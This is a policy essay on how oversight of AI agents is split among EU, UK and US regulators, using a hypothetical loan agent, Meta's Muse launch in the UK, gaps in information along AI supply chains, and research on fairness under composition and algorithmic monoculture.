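Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. On 17 June 2026, an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, listed nine countries that had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves organisations to certify AI products. Twelve had done so partly or had draft laws, and six had appointed nobody.

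In March 2026, Marcelin found only eight countries on the European Commission's official list of single points of contact, the authorities that others should approach first. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also listed eight, and marked three as awaiting final national approval. This list is not a reliable measure of progress, because it omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counts as having made their appointments.

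All 27 countries had named their fundamental-rights bodies by June. In the six countries without a market surveillance authority, these bodies would have had no one to send requests to under the amended rules. The gap has probably done little harm so far, since most high-risk documentation is not yet due.

National designs vary widely. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner, and a Dutch draft law would use ten sectoral authorities. Ireland made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities and also has four notifying authorities and nine fundamental-rights bodies, although one body may have several roles. Before the Irish appointments, *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) found that enforcing the relevant product-safety laws alone involved ten Irish agencies and departments.

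In June 2026, Ireland's enterprise minister was the single point of contact, and a National AI Office was due to take over that role and coordinate the other bodies by 2 August. A coordinator should help people who do not know which of the 15 bodies to approach, but it could notice a pattern across them only if the other bodies sent it information.

The law firm CMS gives the EU-wide total in the title of *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Few countries had completed their appointments for the AI Act, so the figure presumably includes many existing product-safety bodies. It is therefore a poor measure of how many people are working on AI.

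Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, reported for the news service MLex that officials saw a risk of inconsistent enforcement because national structures, capacity and approaches differ. The officials hoped that the single points of contact and stronger coordination at EU level would help, but accepted that there was no quick solution.

Some of the difficulty lies in how authorities report problems to each other. Product-safety authorities already have EU-wide groups for each sector. Lewis and colleagues found it unclear whether a problem with AI in medical devices, for example, should reach the AI Office through the medical-device group or through the national AI authority. They also could not tell whether the EU-wide bodies for fundamental rights would deal directly with the European AI Board, where member states coordinate. Because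 of this uncertainty, a warning could be sent by two routes or not be sent at all.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission's AI Office has begun to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which it gained on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Makers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models and others that the Commission designates, also received questions about their extra duties.

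Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. A formal decision requires it to answer. The August letters concerned models, which have their own rules. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers, thought the requests were less simple than the title suggested and saw them as the end of a very cooperative period.

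The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. These could matter more for oversight gaps than the requests, because they bring in information that the Office did not know to ask for. A company that notices its loan agent behaving differently after a model update can now report it through that channel.

Whether the Office can handle all this is less certain. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that governing agents effectively requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. The Omnibus gives the Office more systems to supervise and requires adequate resources for it, but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget process. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but fines in its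 cases about AI systems go to the general EU budget, so a successful case does not directly pay for more staff.

### A lending decision split into parts

Because the strongest powers depend on the high-risk label, a company could try to arrange its software so that no part receives it. For example, a lender might buy three AI components from different vendors. One turns payslips and bank statements into figures, another predicts how much support each customer will need, and a third decides which offers appear on the website. An employee approves each application with a click. No vendor describes its component as assessing creditworthiness, but together the components largely determine who gets credit and at what price.

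The descriptions matter because the Act classifies these uses by "intended purpose", the purpose stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The document reader's provider would have a good case for this exemption.

The law partly addresses this. A listed system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The second component profiles people, but its vendor would argue that a customer-support tool was never on the list. An authority can also re-examine a system whose provider claims the exemption, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

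The best argument is probably that the lender itself has put together a credit-assessment system. The Act treats an organisation as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The lender's financial supervisor could then examine the whole pipeline. A court might disagree, since the Act doesn't define where one AI system ends and another begins, but the argument has at least a plausible legal basis.

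Detecting the combination would be harder, because the authority has a right to full documentation only for high-risk systems. It must therefore suspect the combination before it can demand the best evidence of it. Providers that claim the exemption must register the system and write an assessment, which an authority can request, but the Omnibus removed the summary of their reasons from the public register. A vendor that considers its component outside Annex III altogether does not have to register it.

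Data protection law has already dealt with a similar split. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that produced scores for lenders. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, partly because a narrower reading would have left a gap in people's protection. A data protection authority could apply the same reasoning to the second component, but it would look at how personal data was handled and might not see the prices.

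No one knows how often companies do this. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that firms restructure decision pipelines and divide systems into modules to stay below regulatory thresholds. The argument is conceptual, and its empirical lessons come from engineering students who drop out of university. Companies have a clear incentive to divide systems this way, but Paz documents no lender or other company that has done so.

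### An agent that relies on outside tools

The original loan agent's email, comparison and payment services may run on ordinary software. The Act's duties fall on a defined set of operators, mainly those who provide, use, import or distribute AI systems, and a website that sorts loans by commission isn't one of them. The customer isn't a deployer either, because the Act excludes purely personal use.

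A market surveillance authority can question the money-management company about the agent. It has no clear power under the Act to demand the comparison service's ranking rules, though those rules may be what makes the loans expensive. If the agent is high-risk, suppliers of its tools must agree in writing to give the agent's provider the information the provider needs, and some of that information could reach the authority. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk.

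Two other duties might have helped, but they have the same limit. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after launch and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. A comparison service without AI falls outside that analysis. Member states must also help market surveillance authorities coordinate with other relevant authorities, but the Act ties this duty to high-risk systems and the products that EU safety law covers.

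This is mostly a compositional blind spot, not a remit gap. Consumer law covers the comparison service, financial law covers the lender and the payment, and the GDPR covers the email, so each company answers to some authority. But for an ordinary agent, the Act makes no authority responsible for assessing the system as a whole. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate the division of responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office and could delay intervention. Delay is a particular concern when an agent can apply for a loan and spend the money within minutes.

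### Reasons to keep the authorities separate

Dividing oversight among agencies still lets each one use what it knows about its sector. A financial supervisor knows what a normal interest rate looks like and which complaints to take seriously, and a medical-device authority knows how devices fail. An AI regulator would need years to build the same knowledge, and the sectoral exceptions in the Omnibus suggest that lawmakers valued it.

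Independence is another reason to divide oversight. The AI Office is legally the Commission, which also promotes the use of AI in Europe. A data protection authority that answered to the same leadership might find it harder to object to a project the leadership favoured. The Act therefore requires independent supervisors for police and border AI, and the amended Article 77 preserves the independence of fundamental-rights bodies.

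National authorities are also closer to the people affected and can take complaints in the local language and work with local courts. Even the AI Office relies on them for inspections. If a company blocks the AI Office's officials from entering, the national authority has to help them, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the Office has to ask a national judge.

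These are good reasons for having several authorities, but they don't justify every line that the Act draws between them. Expertise explains why a financial supervisor should examine a lender's AI, but not why the Commission takes over supervision of an identical loan agent when the model's maker sells it. The Act lets national authorities and the Commission investigate jointly, which could combine local knowledge with access to the model. But joint investigations are only for high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries, so a loan agent that harms people only in Ireland would not qualify.

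Centralising oversight further would remove some of these boundaries but increase reliance on the AI Office. National authorities across the EU already depend on it for model information they cannot get themselves. If its staff fall behind, investigations in several countries could stall at once, even where the national authorities have done their own work well.

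## How the United Kingdom and the United States divide the view

Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States has an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Both rely mainly on regulators that predate AI agents, and each regulator applies its own law to the parts of an AI system within its remit. An authority can therefore investigate the loan agent without first deciding whether it is high-risk, but no authority is responsible for the agent as a whole.

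In January 2026, UK ministers asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year. The list in DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), a letter from the government's technology and business departments, ranges from the medicines regulator to the Legal Services Board. It omits two bodies that matter for consumer agents, Ofcom, the communications regulator, which already had its own AI strategy, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in Great Britain.

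### A forum with no powers of its own

Four UK regulators handle much of the oversight of consumer AI products. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting and online safety. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which began in July 2020.

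The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is voluntary, and its *Untangling the regulatory landscape* (2025) describes its role as one of support, not enforcement. It helps its members share what they know and consider new harms. It cannot demand a company's logs, fine anyone or order a member to take a case. If each regulator thinks another should lead, the forum can only encourage them to agree.

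The DRCF is not a legal entity, which affects how it collects evidence. Its *Call for Views* (2025) asked companies, academics and civil society about agentic AI and told them to treat anything they sent as submitted to each of the four regulators. One email therefore reached all four, which is a simple way to close a small gap in what each regulator sees. However, a company that reported a fault in its own product would be telling four enforcers at once, and the notice warned that responses might be subject to freedom of information requests. Companies were probably more willing to describe general problems. The practice also doesn't cover what a regulator learns in an investigation, which it can share only within legal limits.

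The DRCF's March 2026 paper on agentic AI drew on the responses, desk research, and workshops on future scenarios. As mentioned earlier, the DRCF warned in it that a network of agents can cause harm even if each agent appears benign. It added that such harm is difficult to detect and attribute. This is a reasoned forecast, not a measurement of deployed agents, and the paper does not set policy for any of the four regulators.

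According to the DRCF's paper, a flaw in one agent can spread to others, so the company where a customer notices a problem may not be the one that caused it. When agents blend datasets without human involvement, it can become unclear which organisation is responsible for the data. The DRCF also describes "choice outsourcing", in which people leave more of the searching and comparing to an assistant. Sellers might then compete to be selected by the assistant instead of offering the best product or price. Each sale would look ordinary, so only someone who could compare many assistants and sellers would notice that competition had weakened.

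### Meta Muse comes to the UK

The four regulators soon had a real product to deal with in Muse, a personal AI agent from Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. Muse can send emails, manage a calendar, book travel and buy things. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) also lists renewing car insurance and chasing refunds. According to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), Meta reported in October that Muse had gained more than 10 million users in the US and Canada in its first six weeks.

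On 30 October 2026, the four regulators published a joint statement on personal agents. According to the DRCF, it explained how existing law applied to these agents, described each regulator's work already under way and promised further cooperation. Ten days later, Ingham (2026) reported that Meta would launch its Muse AI assistant in the UK within weeks.

The regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November. The DRCF lists the recipients as the Chancellor, the secretaries of state responsible for digital policy and for business, and the minister for AI. In the letter, the regulators complained that firms had not been consistently early or open with all the relevant regulators, but acknowledged that some had engaged early and constructively. The passage Loosemore quotes names no firm.

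This complaint matters because the UK system depends on companies approaching several authorities. A company might discuss personal data with the Information Commissioner's Office for months without telling the Financial Conduct Authority, which then learns about the product from the news. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum can help the regulators discover this, but it gives them no power to make the company talk to them.

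Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, eight days after the letter. Three of the four regulators published statements that day, and two of them had obtained something from Meta.

The ICO got a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for Meta Muse. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, says the scheme would let the regulator scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. That is much closer to a monitor's view than regulators usually get. The statement does not specify what Meta will report, how often, or what would happen if Meta withdrew. The ICO could still use its legal powers to demand information, but it would have to know what to ask for.

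According to the CMA (2026), it got Meta to make its terms and conditions fairer to consumers after Meta told it about the planned launch of Muse and the two held discussions over several weeks. The CMA did not reveal which clauses had changed, as Radar Digital points out, and it did not formally approve Muse. It promised to review how Muse works in practice, which is sensible because fair terms are little evidence that an agent makes fair recommendations. If it finds that Meta has broken consumer law, it can fine the company without going to court.

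The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The page named no company, and the FCA announced no commitment from Meta. A business cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, and the FCA reserved the right to intervene if one offered regulated services without permission. Albu lists activities that may need authorisation, including payment services, financial promotions, financial advice and credit broking. The loan agent might need authorisation for credit broking.

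Financial regulation may still have influenced the product. Faisal (2026), in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*, reports that the UK version, unlike the American one, cannot initially read bank statements or access balances, investments or mortgage details. Meta said it would connect Muse to UK banking services only after engaging with regulators and getting any licences it needed. But an agent that renews car insurance is already close to performing a regulated activity, and whether it is carrying one out depends on exactly what it does for the customer.

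An update could change that. Stan reports that the FCA expects some products to need authorisation at launch and others to need it later. The FCA also plans to keep assessing how agentic services change. To do this well, the FCA will need to hear about changes that Meta might describe to the ICO as improvements to the user experience.

The regulators also set up a shared form for reporting consumer rights, privacy and payment problems with Muse or other agents. This may be the most useful of the November measures for finding harms that fall under more than one regulator, because a customer can explain in one place what the agent read, what it promised and what it bought. But the form depends on people noticing that something went wrong.

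### What Ofcom can reach

By Faisal's count, Ofcom published no launch-day statement. Its authority over an agent like Muse is the least certain of the four and depends on what the agent does with online content. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom regulates search services and user-to-user services, where people can encounter content from other users. The DRCF explains that an agent may count as a search service if it searches more than one website or database, for example to compare prices at different shops.

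The provider of a regulated search service must assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, such as fraud, or content that is harmful to children. Muse browses websites and compares prices, so it might qualify as such a service, although Meta offers it only to adults. If the loan agent sends every request to one comparison service, it may be searching a single database and so fall outside the Act. If it visits the lenders' own websites instead, the Act may cover it, even though the customer sees the same list of loans.

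Where the Act applies, Ofcom could ask how the provider keeps fraudulent lenders out of the results. It could not use these duties to challenge a lawful lender's interest rate, an unfair contract term or the agent's use of somebody's email. Its telecoms powers mostly concern the companies that carry the agent's traffic rather than what the agent recommends.

### Harms that could fall between the four

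Steering like that in the loan example is the most likely compositional blind spot, because an agent can find signs of money trouble in someone's email even without a connection to their bank. The ICO would have authority over the use of the data, the CMA over how the agent presented the offers, and the FCA over any credit. None of the arrangements announced in November clearly gives anyone a record that connects the message to the price. There is no evidence that Muse steers people this way, but the regulators have no obvious way to check.

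Discrimination may be another gap. The DRCF warns that highly personalised systems can inadvertently discriminate when they tailor prices or opportunities to what they infer about people. UK law already prohibits much of this, so the problem is mainly visibility, because the Equality and Human Rights Commission is not a DRCF member. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), organisations and experts told the Prime Minister that the government's approach was failing to protect human rights. They noted that ministers had missed a 14 November deadline to answer a parliamentary committee's report on AI, which named equality, privacy and an effective remedy as the main principles to protect.

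To get an effective remedy, people need somebody to complain to, and the DRCF itself expects that opaque interactions between agents could make it harder for them to work out which organisation to contact.

Interactions between pricing agents might expose a remit gap. The CMA can act against collusion, but competition law mainly prohibits agreements and other coordination between companies. If pricing agents separately learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable, there may be no coordination to prohibit. The CMA could open a market investigation, which doesn't require a breach of the law, but these investigations take much longer than pricing software takes to change prices.

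Responsibility for overseeing public services is less clear. Loosemore notes that citizens using public services are not these regulators' primary concern, and argues that the government should set its own rules before technology companies do so by default. An agent might copy a wrong detail from an old email into a benefits claim. The ICO covers public bodies and could examine the personal data, but none of the four regulators decides who should receive the benefit or corrects a wrong award.

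The UK also has weak oversight of the underlying models. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is a government research body, not a regulator. No UK authority has powers over general-purpose models comparable to those of the EU's AI Office, and regulators often have little authority over a company's technology suppliers.

### The United States splits the view by sector and by state

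The United States also has no general AI regulator, and it divides consumer protection among more bodies than the UK does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest remit. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, whether or not they involve AI, but the law excludes banks from its authority. In the loan example, it could investigate the money-management company and the comparison service but would have to leave the customer's bank to the federal banking agencies.

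The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces consumer-finance law against lenders and could examine the loan. No federal agency corresponds to the ICO, and health privacy law would not help much with the email. The main federal health privacy statute covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so an email about an illness generally loses that protection once it is in the patient's own inbox and an ordinary app reads it.

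Even with a perfectly joined record, the steering might not fit one of these agencies' usual cases. Federal law bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, but not illness or job loss. An authority would probably have to treat the steering as an unfair or abusive practice instead. If the steering affected a protected group more than others, the statistical evidence would count for less than it once did, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone.

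Other agencies oversee particular uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports on automated vehicles, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination by employers. Each can observe deployers in its field well but has little reason to study the general-purpose model that a hospital, a carmaker and an employer might all use.

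| Part of the system | Main US overseers | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, which build the most advanced models | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and some states | Ordinary harm in products that other companies build on the models |
| Deployers | Banking, medical, transport and employment agencies | Changes in a model that several sectors share |
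| Consumer harm | The FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state attorneys general | The private data that explains why a customer received an offer |

The federal government's view of frontier developers has depended heavily on the developers' cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, was set up to test models under voluntary agreements. Like the ICO's scheme with Meta, these agreements can provide more technical detail than a formal demand would, but only while the company wants to continue.

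The FTC has a stronger tool, the power to order companies to answer detailed questions for a study without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it used this power to ask seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. A similar study of shopping and finance agents could let the FTC compare several companies' systems, but only on the questions it thought to ask.

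### State laws and federal attempts to override them

US states have written their own AI laws while Congress has argued about a national one. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's financial regulator a role in overseeing large developers.

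These laws give state officials an enforceable right to information about frontier developers, but they focus on severe events. California defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI loan agent that overcharged a million people by $100 each would cause $100 million of harm, but this would probably go unreported under such a law.

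A different Californian authority, the state's privacy agency, oversees deployers. From January 2027, it will require many businesses to tell people when they use automated technology to make significant decisions about them, including lending decisions. However, California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers, which includes much of what lenders hold. The money-management company's customers could therefore have different rights over different parts of the same recommendation.

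The US federal government has tried twice to override state AI laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and neither attempt stopped California's frontier AI law from taking effect.

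Supporters of a single national rule reasonably object that a small company may struggle with the cost of following 50 sets of requirements. The effect on oversight would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress cancelled developers' reporting duties without creating federal ones, officials would lose information they now have a right to receive. If Congress instead required developers to report the same information to a federal agency, that agency could compare incidents across the country, but its failure would also affect every state.

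### Sector regulators or a central AI body

At a parliamentary event described in DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Ofcom's Cristina Luna-Esteban argued for sector regulators on the grounds that AI applications and their risks differ significantly between sectors. She also said Ofcom is ready to use its existing powers where necessary. The CMA's discussions with Meta support relying on existing powers. The CMA had a legal basis for asking Meta to change its terms before Muse had any official UK users, when a new AI regulator would probably still have been hiring staff.

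Companies tend to agree. In IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk based approach to agentic AI*, Sarah Meyers of the DRCF reports that organisations preferred building on current law to passing new primary legislation specifically for agents. They have an obvious interest in fewer new rules, but they also asked for more clarity about how the regulators would coordinate, so even people who like the current system find its boundaries confusing.

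Proposals for a central body often leave sector regulators in place. Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, would create an AI Authority to align the regulators' approaches and look for gaps in their responsibilities. The bill has not become law. In the United States, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent oversight body in 2023. It would license and audit companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, and cooperate with other enforcers, so that a model's faults could be found before they reached every sector at once.

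Narayan (2026), the UK minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee in September that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, and was considering the full range of possible interventions.

An AI Authority like the one in Lord Holmes's bill could find remit gaps by comparing the regulators' legal powers, and it might settle who should lead on a product like Muse. The loan steering would be harder to detect. If the regulators sent only their separate conclusions, the Authority would be in the same position as the committee that received identical alarms in the harmless and harmful worlds. It would need the right to request matched records or a test that compares what the agent offers customers with different inboxes.

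## What is lost between model makers, suppliers and deployers

An authority with the right to demand records can get only what companies hold, and the companies behind one AI product may know little about each other's parts. Suppose the money-management company had bought its loan agent instead of writing it, from a software company that built the agent on another firm's general-purpose model and connected it to the comparison service. Four companies would then contribute to each recommendation, and some knowledge would be lost each time one of them passed its work to the next.

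### Following the loan agent down the chain

The model maker knows what data it used for training, how the model performed in tests and where it tends to fail, but it probably doesn't know that anyone uses the model to choose loans. The EU's AI Act requires the maker to tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, and about the type and origin of its training data. The detailed safety-test results for the most capable models go to the AI Office instead. A software company that builds on the model might therefore learn that it sometimes makes mistakes with numbers, but not how often it confuses monthly and annual interest rates.

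Better documents would solve only part of this. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model maker cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools and permissions. An update that makes the model follow instructions more closely could lead the agent to take "I need this soon" more literally and mark more loan requests as urgent. The model maker would see an improvement, and the software company would have to test the whole agent again to find the side effect.

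The comparison service knows how it ranks lenders and which of them pay commission. How much of this it must reveal depends mainly on its contract with the software company. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but they are voluntary, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt they will produce the cooperation that agents need. A small software company also has little bargaining power over a comparison service with many other clients.

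When the software company sells the finished agent, it knows which instructions it wrote for the model and which cases it never tested. If the agent is high-risk, the buyer must receive instructions for use that state its accuracy and foreseeable risks. If it isn't, the contract determines what information the buyer receives.

If a buyer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general assistant to assess whether people can repay a loan, the buyer takes on the provider's legal duties. Under this year's amendments, the original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for tests. However, it doesn't have to do any of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. This exception protects suppliers from having to support a use they ruled out,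 but it also means that a buyer who ignores the warning has the least information about the system.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose system cannot avoid the high-risk label with a disclaimer if its other materials suggest that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Information also has to travel back up the chain. The money-management company hears complaints, and the customer knows things that no company does, such as whether the loan was urgent. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) argues that companies need a way to report problems to whichever supplier is best placed to fix them. The AI Act requires such reporting for risks and serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The provider must then investigate a serious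 incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific duty to report the results.

### Why no participant has the full picture

The many-hands problem concerns knowledge as well as accountability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a regulated firm may not learn about a risk in an AI system it bought. The supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, may not know it created the risk, or may have supplied a part that is harmless until it interacts with somebody else's.

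A duty to disclose helps only when a supplier has the missing information. Brown describes a hospital tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and uses another company's voice recognition to add the doctor's spoken comments to the report. Suppose the voice software handles ordinary speech well but drops the word "no" in a noisy ward. Its maker has good test results and the X-ray software has read the image correctly, but the hospital receives a report that contradicts itself or, worse, one that is wrong with no contradiction to reveal the error. Neither supplier has concealed anything, so somebody has to test the combined tool in a ward to find the fault.

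Agents add a problem that is harder to document. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that an agent developed elsewhere may tolerate risks differently from the firm that uses it, and that the firm cannot easily identify or correct the difference. A cautious lender could therefore be running an agent that takes more risk than the lender would, even if every contract term and specification is accurate.

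The same paper proposes keeping the regulated firm primarily responsible while also making suppliers legally responsible in proportion to their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. One objection is that several responsible parties will blame each other, whereas a single one has every reason to demand information from its suppliers. A large bank can make such demands effectively, but a small firm that must accept a model maker's standard terms is less able to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite American experience of software suppliers pushing risk management onto the people who use their products.

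### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

Even if every company shared what it knew and tested its own part for fairness, the combination could still be unfair. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved this mathematically. They mainly use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances of a good outcome. For any two people u and v,

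|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v),

where p is a person's chance of the good outcome and D, between 0 and 1, is how different the two people are for that purpose.

Suppose the money-management app has room for one offer on its home screen. A furniture shop and a cheap lender compete for the space, and the shop wins whenever both bid. Anna and Ben are equally suitable for the loan, so D is 0 and the lender must treat them alike. It bids for each with probability 0.5. Anna has just moved house, so the shop bids for her with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2. This is also fair, because they differ as furniture customers.

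The loan appears only if the lender bids and the shop doesn't. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for Anna and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for Ben. Ben is four times as likely to see the cheap loan, although an auditor who examined either company would find nothing wrong.

Dwork and Ilvento show that, except in trivial cases, bidders for any two tasks can each be fair on their own but unfair in combination, whatever rule decides between competing bids. They also cite an observational study in which job advertisements meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed heavily for some groups' attention.

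A simple remedy is for the app to choose one of the two companies at random and let only that company decide whether to show its offer. If each is chosen half the time, Anna and Ben each see the loan with probability 0.25. The app can do this without changing either company's software, but it sells less advertising, because Anna's screen would be empty 35% of the time instead of 10%.

Attempts to fix the problem from inside one company can go wrong. In another of their examples, a household-goods seller outbids a recruiter for the attention of new mothers. The recruiter notices that too few women see its advertisements and bids more to reach all women. The totals for men and women then balance, but the extra advertisements go to women without young children, so new mothers still miss out. The recruiter may have no lawful way to find this out, because employment rules can prevent it from collecting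 data on who is a parent.

Unfairness can also build up when several companies make the same kind of decision. Suppose Anna is a slightly better credit risk than Ben, with D equal to 0.1. Each of five lenders approves her with probability 0.2 and him with probability 0.1, a difference within the limit. If the lenders decide independently, her chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and his is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 26. With 50 lenders it would almost disappear because both would be nearly certain of a loan, but few people apply to that many.

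Testing parts alone can also make a fair system look unfair. Dwork and Ilvento build fair systems from parts that look unfair on their own, so an auditor who rejects a component without seeing the rest may remove the part that made the system fair.

### When every company rejects the same person

The calculation for Anna and Ben assumed independent lenders. If all five lenders use the same model, Ben's second application adds little to his chance of approval. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call widespread reliance on one algorithm a monoculture, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out.

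*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why checks on single companies miss people whom every company rejects. Suppose three companies assess the same ten great candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If they all reject the same two, those two get no job offers. If their rejections don't overlap, every candidate gets at least one offer. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

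Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether sharing training data makes models fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the models failed independently. A result above 1 means that every model failed more of the same people than chance would explain. They trained models for different tasks on German credit records and US census data, sometimes giving all the models the same examples and sometimes giving each its own. Sharing the data generally concentrated the failures, although the error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed much of it.

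The results for shared general-purpose models were mixed. In the image experiments, models built on a shared model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. Sharing a component does not always make outcomes more alike, so a regulator that only counts shared components could be misled.

Toups and colleagues then examined commercial products, using a three-year audit of services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit covered eleven datasets and three competing systems for each task. In the table, the expected rate is the product of the three systems' error rates.

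| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Judging sentiment in text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Difficult cases could explain some of this excess. Toups and colleagues reply that difficulty depends on who is judging, and that they had no trouble labelling the emotions in a sample of faces that all three systems got wrong. Improvements to individual systems also did little for the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

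Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Buying from several suppliers therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

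Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

A second simulation provides a real counterargument. Employers filled a fixed number of posts, and the applicants who got jobs were happier with them when every employer used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. Since the number of posts was fixed, the shared model changed who was left out but did not reduce employment. The average satisfaction of successful applicants does not include the people left out.

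*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. Each applicant had a unique ID, so the researchers could follow one person across employers. Among those who applied for ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce.

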